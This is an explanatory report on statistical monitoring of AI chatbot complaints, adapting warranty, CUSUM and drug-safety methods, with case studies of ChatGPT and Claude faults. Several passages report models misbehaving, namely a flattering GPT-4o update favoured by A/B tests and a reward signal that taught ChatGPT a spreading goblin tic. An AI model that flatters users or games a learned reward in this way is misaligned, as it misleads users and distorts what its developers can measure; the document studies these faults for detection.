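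The method can also account for lifetimes that depend on the sale date. Ye and Ng give the example of a heater, which lasts longer if a customer buys it in summer and doesn't use it until winter. A fox that a parent buys in November and wraps for Christmas has a similar idle period. Connected products can make this correction unnecessary, because the server can record when each toy first went online. However, the model supplier may hold this record while the toymaker has the returns.

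### Reports still on their way

Reporting delay makes the most recent figures too low. If 60% of reports arrive within a week of the failure, a company that has 30 reports a week later should expect about 50 in the end:

expected final count = reports received / share that normally arrive in that time

Suppose 60% of reports arrive within one week of the failure, 80% within two, 90% within three and all of them within four. With 50 reportable failures every week, the company's chart of the last four weeks would show 50, 45, 40 and 30. Failures would seem to be falling steadily, although the number per week hasn't changed. Dividing each week's count by the share of reports expected so far gives 50 for every week, but the latest estimate is the least certain. Chance variation in the 30 reports alone gives it a range of about 34 to 71.

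The shares have to come from failures old enough for late reports to have arrived. They also have to remain stable. If a new feedback button raises the share that arrives in the first week to 90%, the company will receive 45 of the 50 reports by then, and the old correction will give an estimate of 75 instead of 50. Publicity lowers that share when it prompts people to report old incidents, as Toyota owners did in 2010. Some delays depend on a deadline. Ye and Ng mention a rush of claims just before warranties expire, and chatbot subscribers might similarly save their complaints for the renewal date.

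### Dividing the false alarms among cells

A large company has thousands of cells to watch, and some will be high by chance. *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases* (Wu and Meeker, 2002) presents a procedure for this problem and illustrates it with car warranty data. The procedure compares the claims in each cell with the number expected for units of that age, and divides an overall allowance for false alarms among the comparisons. Graphs then show the engineer which data triggered the alarm. The method needs no theory of how products age, because each column has its own expected rate.

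Suppose the toymaker in the fox table accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm across the six cells and gives each an equal share, about 0.17%. From experience, it expects 20 returns of version 3 in the first month. Under a Poisson model, the probability of 35 or more is 0.15%, so the alarm goes off at 35, and the actual 40 returns exceed that. For version 1 in its third month, with ten expected returns, the alarm goes off at 21. This smaller cell needs more than double its expected count to set off the alarm, compared with 75% above the expected count for the larger cell.

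The shares don't have to be equal. The toymaker might give most of the allowance to the first month, when it can still stop shipments. If each first-month cell gets 0.3% and the other three share the remaining 0.1%, the threshold for version 3 falls only from 35 to 34, and the threshold for version 1 in its third month rises from 21 to 23. How the allowance is divided therefore matters less than the number of units in each cell. A real table also gains cells every month, so the analyst has to keep part of the allowance for later ones.

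Becker and Wallace, in *Eighty Ways to Spell Refrigerator*, describe how the refrigerator maker Sub-Zero prepared its claims for this kind of monitoring. Staff had been choosing from about 250 failure codes and often used a few general ones. An analyst dealt with problems such as 52 spellings of "compressor", and software then grouped 400,000 records by their text instead of their codes. Sub-Zero estimated that this would cut the time needed to define a problem by 64 days. That estimate concerns the sorting of claims, not how well the alarms work.

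Replaying old data provides better evidence. In Warranty Week's *Warranty Webinar* (2005), David Froning of the software company SAS described going through clients' old records month by month to see when an alarm would have gone off for a problem they eventually noticed. He reported that the alarm would generally have come three to four months earlier. SAS sold such systems, and replaying only known problems doesn't count false alarms. An AI company could run a fairer test on its own archive by also replaying periods in which it found no fault.

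### Adding up small excesses

Yashchin classes Wu and Meeker's procedure as a Shewhart-type method, a family of charts that compare each new figure with a limit. A modest but lasting rise may never cross such a limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries part of the evidence from one week into the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of reports in week t, and k is a reference value between the normal count and the count the company wants to detect. Weeks with more than k reports raise the sum, and weeks with fewer lower it. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. The company investigates when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

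For Poisson counts that rise from an average of 10 to 15, the best value is

k = (15 − 10) / ln(15 / 10) = 12.3

A count of 12.3 would fit the two averages equally well. Anything higher is evidence for the rise, and anything lower is evidence against it. In this invented example, the average rises from 10 to 15 at the start of week 5:

| Week | Reports | Reports minus k | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
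| 1 | 9 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 17 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.7 | 10.8 |

With a threshold of 10, the alarm goes off in week 8. The highest weekly count was 17, so a rule that requires a rise of three standard deviations, or 20 reports in one week, would not have triggered yet. The chart also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last at zero in week 4, so the company should look at what it released around week 5.

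A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. For this example the approximate averages are:

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM above 5 | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| CUSUM above 10 | 6 years | 4.5 weeks |
| CUSUM above 15 | 45 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 20 or more reports in one week | 5.5 years | 8 weeks |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 10 has about as many false alarms as the single-week rule but detects the rise in little more than half the time. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 delays detection by two weeks and makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. A company with one chart might not need the higher threshold, but with 1,000 charts, a threshold of 10 would produce about three false alarms a week, and 15 would produce one every two or three weeks. These figures assume independent reports,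 and overdispersion would make false alarms more frequent.

The reference value also has to change with exposure. If people use the chatbot 20% more, the normal count rises to 12 and the count to detect rises to 18, so k becomes 14.8. A company that left k at 12.3 would soon get an alarm caused by growth in use. Manufacturers face the same problem as sales rise and fall over a product's life, and *On dynamically monitoring aggregate warranty claims* (2020) proposes a chart whose control limit changes over time.

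### CUSUM charts at IBM

Statisticians have designed CUSUM charts for car warranty claims, and Yashchin's version ran at IBM's personal computer business. It differs from the textbook chart because warranty data keep changing. Computers shipped in June produce more failures in July and August, so the figure for June is never final until the warranty ends. Yashchin's program therefore recalculates every chart from the beginning, which IBM did weekly. It moves through the rows of the warranty table in order and gives more weight to cohorts with more months of use:

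S(i) = max(0, γ × S(i−1) + w(i) × (X(i) − k))

X(i) is the failure rate of cohort i, w(i) is its weight, and γ, usually between 0.7 and 1, gradually reduces the influence of older cohorts. The program flags a part if the sum exceeds the threshold at any point in the sequence. To set the threshold, it simulates about 2,000 histories of a fault-free part and finds the level that only a small share of them exceed, typically less than 1%.

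The weights can hide a problem in new cohorts because old cohorts have the most use. Yashchin adds two tests of recent cohorts for parts that IBM was still buying, where an early warning could keep more bad units from reaching customers.

Such a system can easily run 100,000 charts in parallel, so engineers also need a measure of severity to decide which flagged parts to examine first. Yashchin judged from users' feedback that the system was usable and powerful, but did not report how many faults it found early or how many false alarms it raised. The IBM case is good evidence that a large company can run these charts routinely, but only weak evidence of how much they help.

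### Short-lived versions and self-selected users

The fox table was based on the assumption that each toy kept its version. A chatbot developer may move all users to a new model overnight and replace that model a month later. No version then lasts long enough to fill the later columns. The rows and diagonals also cover the same cells, because everyone uses the new version in the same weeks. An article published on release day therefore affects exactly the same cells as a fault in the release.

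If the company offers both versions at once, users who choose the new one may use it differently from those who choose the old one. *How Do Heterogeneities in Operating Environments Affect Field Failure Predictions* (Ye, Hong and Xie, 2013) cites a survey of washer-dryer owners. Among those who washed one to four loads a week, 14% made a warranty claim, compared with 25% of those who washed more than eight. Suppose these heavy users made up 20% of one model's buyers and 60% of another's, and the rest were light users. At these rates, 16% of the first group and 21% of the second would make claims, even if the machines were identical. A new chatbot version that attracts the most active users could look worse than the old one for the same reason.

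Ye and his co-authors also show that a high failure rate among new units, which manufacturers tend to blame on defects, can come from harsh use. The units under the most strain fail first, and those that remain have a lower failure rate. Likewise, complaints about a chatbot could decline in the weeks after launch, even though the model is as faulty as before, because the users with the riskiest questions have already complained or left.

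### What age means for a chatbot

A model doesn't wear out, so the number of weeks since its release may be the wrong measure of age. Reliability engineers already measure the age of some machines by use instead of calendar time. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data*, describe 1,800 networked office machines that reported their use every week. Over 70 weeks, 69 of them failed. The analysis adds up each machine's past use and predicts a higher risk of failure for machines that have been used heavily.

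For the chatbot toys whose filters weakened in long conversations, age could be the number of messages so far. Suppose a million conversations begin, 100,000 go beyond ten messages and 10,000 go beyond 50, and the toy gives ten inappropriate answers in each of these three stages. That is 30 failures per million conversations overall, but among the conversations that reached each stage, the rate rises from ten per million to 100 and then 1,000. Censoring matters here too, because a child who likes what the toy is saying may keep talking, while one who finds it upsetting may stop.

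If a fault depends on what a chatbot has stored about a user, the columns should show the amount of stored material or the months since the user turned memory on. An update doesn't reset either measure. Users can bring two years of memories to a model released yesterday, and those memories may cause the new model to fail in its first week.

### Launches and control groups

A launch can also prompt complaints by itself. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. From August 7 to 14, 2025, after the release of GPT-5, users wrote 4,898 posts, roughly five times the usual number. At least 27% were complaints about the change. Many of these complaints were about OpenAI removing the older GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of whether GPT-5 was more likely to give a wrong answer. A CUSUM of all complaints would have triggered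 an alarm that week, as it would after almost any unpopular launch.

The best remedy is a staged rollout with a concurrent control group. The company gives the new version to a random 10% of users and keeps everyone else on the old one over the same weeks. Random selection keeps users' choices about whether to upgrade from affecting the comparison, and both groups see the same news. If the versions are equally good and people use them equally, about 10% of complaints should come from the new version. With 60 complaints across both groups, the company would expect six from the new version. If it received 15, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about one in 1,500. A news article that tripled complaints in both groups would raise the expected number to 18 but leave the expected share at 10%.

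The company should randomize users, not conversations, so that faults that build up in memory have time to appear. It should also continue the comparison for several weeks, because some early complaints are reactions to novelty.

A control group cannot correct a poor measure of failure. OpenAI's A/B tests had a control group and still favored the flattering GPT-4o update. A control group also doesn't help if the new version's mistakes are harder to notice. A small rollout exposes fewer users to each fault. The made-up medicine in the earlier example, which drew an average of one complaint every two weeks, would draw an average of one every 20 weeks among a tenth of the users. Small rollouts are therefore better at catching common faults than rare ones. For rare faults, the company can keep tracking reports by version after the full release, and still compare user groups or look for a decline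 after repairs.

### Emotional attachment in ChatGPT posts

Outsiders can't assign users to versions, but they can study public posts. Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to find 128 recurring features, discarded those that were too general, too rare or off topic, and had a language model label the posts for the remaining 86. They then plotted each feature's share of posts over time and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major model releases. They counted a bend as stable if it appeared in at least 50 of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

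Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy, and posts about feeling attached to it, both began to rise when GPT-4o was released on May 13, 2024. The two groups were mostly separate, with 2,253 posts about therapy, 2,926 about attachment, and only 364 in both. The evidence for the rise is persuasive because related features, such as personal stories of ChatGPT's benefits, turned upward on the same date. The link to GPT-4o is less certain. The trend line could change slope only at one of 12 release dates, so a change that began a few weeks before or after a release would also have been placed at one of those dates. OpenAI had also introduced memory in April and released an advanced voice mode in July. The researchers do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

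They also tested how early a monitor could have found it. Their method, PuLSE, checks each day whether a chosen feature has become more than 5% more common in posts than in the past. It limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, here to 10% across the features it is tracking, whereas a CUSUM will give one if it runs long enough. PuLSE also learns a new set of features when the old set no longer describes the posts well, and an analyst can restart the tests on the day of a release.

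The earliest alert about therapy would have come on October 29, 2024, 24 weeks after GPT-4o's release and about six months before the flattering update made headlines. That date is the best result from several versions of the test, and it depends on choices the researchers made with hindsight, including picking the therapy features by hand. With the features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the monitor gave no alert, and a broader feature about medical and psychological advice led to later alerts. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought them important. An analyst already worried about emotional dependence could probably have seen the change in October 2024, but it is much less clear that someone without that suspicion would have noticed it.

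Even a correct alert would have shown a change in what people discussed, not a fault in the model's behavior. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not attachment described positive effects of ChatGPT. An investigator would still have had to check whether the model was giving these users harmful answers.

The posts also can't show how common such use was. Reddit's users are younger, more educated and more often male than the general population. Most ChatGPT users never post there, and those who do choose topics that seem worth posting about. Posts about programming became less frequent over the three years, and the researchers think this may be because it had become routine or because programmers had moved to specialized forums. A use can therefore grow while posts about it become rarer. Conversely, emotional attachment or support came up in at least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5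 in its launch week, although an OpenAI study put companionship and social or emotional issues at about 2% of ChatGPT messages. These are shares of complaints and messages, so neither is the share of users who had become dependent on the model.

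## Finding groups and settings that are over-represented in reports

A fault often affects one setting, version or group of users much more than the others, which then accounts for more than its share of the reports. Drug-safety analysts look for this disproportionality by comparing reports about one drug with reports about all the others, because they usually don't know how many people take each drug. A chatbot company can do the same, and it can also compare a setting's share of complaints with its share of conversations.

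### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot recommends nonexistent medicines more often in voice mode than in text. It sorts 10,000 complaints by setting and subject:

| | Nonexistent medicine | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mode | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| Text | c = 48 | d = 9,552 | 9,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the subject's share of complaints in voice mode by its share in text:

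PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.5% = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = 6.2

The PRR and the ROR are close when the subject makes up a small share of the complaints in both settings. Definitions of the PRR vary. Under the one in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026), the PRR is voice mode's share of the complaints about nonexistent medicines divided by its share of all other complaints, which gives 5.1. Swapping the table's rows and columns in this way doesn't change the ROR. European Medicines Agency staff used the ROR in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues).

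A study of drugs that may cause muscle breakdown, *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), gives the usual 95% interval for the ROR:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For voice mode, the interval runs from 3.2 to 11.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 complaints in the smallest cell, so collecting thousands more complaints about other things would barely narrow the interval.

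The PRR comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which counted a combination of drug and side effect as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what would be expected if its rows and columns were unrelated. When they are unrelated, chi-squared exceeds 4 by chance in about one table in 20. The voice-mode table has a chi-squared of 40.

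Evans and his co-authors applied these criteria to British reports from 1996 to 1998 about 15 new drugs, and found 481 signals. On further evaluation, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed more investigation. The many known side effects are good evidence that the method finds real problems, but they don't show how many it misses. Signals like the 13% can also appear in complaints about AI. For example, a chatbot setting that is popular with nurses will draw more complaints about medicines, even if its answers are no worse than in other settings.

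The right threshold depends on how serious a false alarm would be. The muscle-breakdown study required more than 100 reports for each drug. Applying the same minimum to AI reports would exclude voice mode and most rare faults.

### What the ratio cancels and what it leaves in

The ROR can be calculated without knowing exposure. The number of complaints in each cell is the number of conversations in that setting multiplied by the failure rate and the reporting rate, so the number of voice conversations appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A general readiness to complain cancels too. If voice users complained three times as often about everything, the top row would contain 36 and 1,164 complaints, and the ROR would still be 6.2.

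A difference that affects only one subject doesn't cancel out of the ratio. For example, voice users may mishear the name of a real medicine and complain that it doesn't exist, which would raise the ratio without any fault in the model's advice.

The ratio also depends on the other complaints. If voice mode failed twice as often as text in every respect, all its complaints would double and the ROR would be 1, hiding the difference. The ratio would instead exaggerate the difference if half the complaints about text concerned formatting, such as badly laid-out tables, which spoken answers can't have. Without those 4,800 complaints, nonexistent medicines make up 1% of the text complaints instead of 0.5%, and the PRR falls from 6 to 3. The company should therefore compare the settings only on subjects that could come up in both.

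### Why small counts need shrinking

A company that compares 200 settings on 500 subjects has 100,000 cells, most of them nearly empty. The expected count in each cell, if setting and subject were unrelated, is

expected = (row total × column total) / all complaints

For voice mode and nonexistent medicines, the expected number of complaints is 400 × 60 / 10,000 = 2.4, so the 12 observed complaints are five times the expected number. In a cell with an expected count of 0.01, a single complaint is 100 times the expected number. About one such cell in 100 will contain a complaint by chance, so if there are 10,000 of these cells, about 100 will show a ratio of 100 or more.

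Bayesian shrinkage restrains these ratios by starting from a prior, an assumption about how large the true ratios are likely to be before anyone looks at the cell. In a simple example from Tan and colleagues, the prior is a gamma distribution with an average of 1, and the estimate becomes

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
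| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5 | 4.3 |

The prior dominates when there is one report and matters much less when there are 100. The same calculation gives the probability that the true ratio is above 1. After one report in the first cell, that probability is 80%, below the 95% that Tan and colleagues mention as a possible cutoff. A second report would raise it to 96%.

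Choosing the prior by hand is somewhat arbitrary, so a widely used method, the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, estimates it from the whole table. It assumes that most combinations have ratios near 1 and a few have much higher ratios, then fits a mixture of these two groups to all the counts. Tan and colleagues warn that the method performs poorly on tables with many zeros, many of which represent impossible combinations, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill. A table of chatbot complaints would contain similar zeros, since a text-only version can't mispronounce a name.

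Shrinkage is a good way to decide which of 100,000 cells to examine first, but it does not justify ignoring a complaint that somebody can check, such as a single report of a nonexistent medicine.

### When one flood of reports hides another problem

All these ratios compare a setting with the rest of the complaints, so a sudden flood elsewhere in the table can change them. Analysts call it masking when the flood hides a signal. In the voice-mode example, three invented floods change the PRR without any change in how often the chatbot fails:

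| Additional complaints | Shares compared | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% and 0.5% | 6 |
| 600 text users, prompted by a viral post, report old cases of nonexistent medicines | 3% and 6.4% | 0.47 |
| 3,600 voice users protest because the company removed a popular voice | 0.3% and 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 9,600 text users complain about a price rise | 3% and 0.25% | 12 |

The first two floods hide the signal, and the third doubles it.

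Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured masking in 20.7 million reports to the FDA for *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue) outside the jaw. A few groups of drugs dominated the osteonecrosis reports: drugs that were the subject of lawsuits, drugs that mainly damage the jaw but had reports that didn't name the bone, and glucocorticoids, a known cause of the disease. To check for distortion, the researchers calculated the ROR for 34 common drugs, such as antihistamines and statins, that have no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis. Without it, these drugs should have scored about 1, but all 34 scored below 1, with a median of 0.16. A drug that doubled the risk compared with these would have scored only about 0.3 and looked protective.

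Removing the reports about the dominant drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. If the estimates for the 34 drugs rose by the same factor, their median would still be below 0.4, so some distortion may have remained.

The same study shows how a campaign can inflate a reporting odds ratio (ROR). The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis, but lawyers had sent 84.5% of those reports. Among reports from health professionals, the ROR was 6.33, close to the 6.24 in Canada's database. An AI company can run a similar check by calculating the ratio separately for complaints sent through its own feedback button and those sent through a law firm or an organized campaign.

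How often masking matters is open to dispute. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events, so masking is still a concern for anyone looking for rare faults. The study compared ADHD drugs with one another, and one drug, methylphenidate, supplied 51.3% of the reports in the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with all reports about children as the background. Methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so its dominance had not hidden one. A company whose complaints mostly concern one popular product should also try more than one comparison group.

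### Comparing reports with use, one report at a time

A company that knows how much people use each setting can compare reports with usage instead of with other complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues propose a test for groups whose share of reports is more than β times their share of users, where β is a factor the analyst chooses. The groups can overlap and don't have to be demographic. The paper gives batches of a medicine as an example, and an AI company could use languages, model versions or personality settings.

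The test has to allow for repeated looks at the data. An analyst who applies an ordinary significance test after every report will sooner or later find an excess that is due to chance. Dai and her co-authors compare three tests that avoid this, and the one they favor works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each report that it will come from the group. After the report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

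1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of users)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts it based on earlier reports. If the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of users, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into more than 1/α dollars is at most α. With several groups, the program runs a separate series of bets for each and multiplies the 1/α target by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below α.

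Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and the stake is 1. A report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If it sends half of them, the money grows by about 20% per report. With α at 10%, the alarm would go off after about 13 reports if this were the only group, 31 if there were 29 groups, and 44 if there were 290. Watching ten times as many groups costs only 13 more reports because the money compounds. (The real program takes somewhat longer, since it starts with a stake of zero.)

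Small groups are much harder to detect. A group with 1% of users and 5% of reports is over-represented by the same factor of five, but with 29 groups it would take about 380 reports, instead of 31, to trigger the alarm.

### From over-representation to risk

A group can send more than its share of reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more for each harm it suffers. Dai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the difference in harm. Suppose a group has 20% of the users and sends 35% of the reports. Its members send 35 / 20 = 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average user. The number of reports per person is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm, so

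over-representation = relative risk × relative over-reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative over-reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If the test has established that over-representation is at least β, and the analyst is willing to assume that relative over-reporting is at most b, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

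With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 2, this lower bound drops to 0.875, and the group might be safer than average. False reports also count toward b, so a group that sends many of them needs a high value of b.

The value of b has to come from outside the reports. A company could estimate it with a random audit of each group's conversations, but an outsider usually has to guess.

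### Tests on vaccine reports and mortgages

The researchers tried the method on real reports to the US vaccine database that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and set α at 0.1 and β at 2, which assumes that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Taking the reports in order of arrival, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With the stricter β = 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on April 5.

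The result is promising because the studies that confirmed the pattern came later and used more data. It could have depended on a lucky ordering of the reports, so the researchers also shuffled all the reports 100 times. In about 80 of the shuffles, the test flagged a group within 100 reports.

However, the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have prompted a real administrator to choose it. Without that clue, an administrator might have watched 1,000 symptoms in each of the 29 groups. That would raise the betting target from $290 to $290,000 and, in the earlier example, the wait from 31 reports to about 69. A symptom that nobody had put on the list would be a larger problem.

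The test also requires each group's share of vaccinations. Government data gave the shares by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied them. If 12% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 45% were men, they would estimate that men aged 18 to 29 made up 5.4%. This estimate is right only if men made up the same proportion of every age group. A chatbot company can count the conversations in each setting directly, although it may know little about its users' age or sex.

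A second experiment was harder because some reports were false. It used records of 183,000 people who were denied mortgages by three large American lenders in 2019. A denial counted as harm if the applicant's debts were healthy relative to income. The researchers divided the applicants into 115 groups and simulated who would complain, varying whether financially healthy or struggling applicants were more likely to do so.

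When everyone who was refused complained, the betting-style test raised its first alarm after an average of 519 reports with β = 1.2 and 9,977 with β = 1.8. Dai and her co-authors therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later. Raising β doesn't invalidate the error limit.

The least favorable case, in which struggling applicants complained most, shows why b matters. With β = 1.6, a faster but approximate test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a true relative risk of only 1.05. One group's relative over-reporting reached 2.7, which lowers the guaranteed relative risk to 1.6 / 2.7, or about 0.6. The betting-style test took 1,688 reports but flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. An AI company that receives many mistaken complaints would do better to use the slower test.

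### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest published case of tracing an AI fault through one over-represented setting. The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. The percentages don't show how common the words were, since a rise of 175% could start from almost nothing.

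The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained online that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI ran a second analysis and found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality setting called Nerdy. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin":

odds ratio = (66.7 / 33.3) / (2.5 / 97.5) ≈ 78

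A response in the Nerdy setting therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as a response elsewhere. By Dai and colleagues' measure, the setting was over-represented by a factor of about 27 (66.7% of goblin mentions divided by 2.5% of responses). The highest possible factor for a setting of that size is 40. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across settings.

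The complaints prompted both analyses, but the 2.5% and the 66.7% came from ChatGPT's logs. The company counted the word whether or not anyone objected to it, so nobody had to assume a value for b. Complaints alone might have pointed to the wrong setting, because people who had chosen a playful assistant may have enjoyed the goblins. If users of the other settings had been 20 times as likely to complain about each mention, the Nerdy setting would have accounted for only 9% of the complaints about goblins, and its over-representation would have been less than 4 instead of 27.

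The fault was also unusually easy to count, because a program can search for one word. Finding every answer that recommends a double dose takes much more judgment. Goblins are also funny, and a less striking fault in a setting that produced 2.5% of responses might not have led anyone to open the logs.

The odds ratio identified the setting to investigate, but OpenAI still had to find out why the goblins were there. Some of them came from the setting's instructions to use playful language. But the mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so the company suspected that training had contributed. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2%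 of the datasets examined.

Because this comparison held the task constant, a difference in subject matter can't explain the result. But the comparison didn't explain why goblins appeared for users who had never chosen the setting. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the training for one personality to the model's general behavior. OpenAI also said the habit could reinforce itself, because answers that earn a high reward can end up among the examples used in a later stage of training, and the next model then learns the habit from them. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions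 of frogs were legitimate.

This explanation is well supported, although OpenAI did not report on a model trained without the reward signal, which would have been a more direct test. The case also shows a weakness of using disproportionality for monitoring. If mentions double both inside and outside a setting, the odds ratio that located the source stays at 78, so only the rate of mentions per response would have shown that the habit was spreading.

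OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Based on the earlier figures, withdrawing the setting alone should have eliminated about two thirds of the goblin mentions, and mentions did drop. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

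## Confirming that a rise in complaints reflects a real fault

OpenAI found the source of the goblins only because it kept investigating after the odds ratio had pointed to one setting. Every signal leaves similar work to do, whether it comes from a high count, a CUSUM alarm or an over-represented group. A sensible order puts the cheap checks first:

1. Check whether exposure or publicity has changed.
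2. Read a random sample of the reports.
3. Match the dates of the failures to releases and other changes.
4. Reproduce the failure.
5. Remove the suspected causes one at a time.
6. See whether reports fall after the fix.

### From a pile of complaints to a cause

Suppose a coding assistant normally receives 1,500 complaints a month about poor answers, and in April it receives 3,000. Use grew by 20%, which accounts for 300 of the extra complaints. Another 200 concern sessions from before April, which suggests that publicity prompted them, as with the old incidents in Toyota's case. About 1,000 of the extra complaints remain unexplained.

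Staff then read 100 of the 3,000 complaints, chosen at random because the complaints that circulate online tend to be the most striking. If 25 of the 100 describe an assistant that forgets decisions from earlier in the session, roughly 500 to 1,000 of all the complaints probably do. A sample of this size also has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given problem behind 3% of the complaints.

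Once staff have separated the complaints about forgetting from the rest, they can see when those failures began and what the company changed just before. If the company releases software every day, several changes could be responsible. Looking at which users are complaining often helps more than the date in telling these changes apart. If the cause is a change that reached only the desktop version, people who use the assistant in a browser should not have the problem.

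Reproducing the failure may take many attempts. By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one attempt in 100. An engineer who tries only 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so 20 good answers don't justify closing the complaint.

Comparisons between versions should use identical hardware and settings. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the system configuration changed, such as the number or version of the processors. Although the model always chose its most likely next word, a tiny rounding difference early in an answer could lead to a different chain of reasoning. An engineer who tests the old version on one set of machines and the new version on another could mistake a difference caused by the machines for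 a fault in the new version.

### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, users complained that the answers of Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
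| Output corruption | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began to investigate in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. As a rough illustration, suppose the company receives 1,000 complaints a week, with a standard deviation of 100, and a misrouted request is three times as likely as any other to draw a complaint. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would add 16 complaints a week, well within the normal variation. Misrouting 16% of them all week would add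 320, more than three standard deviations.

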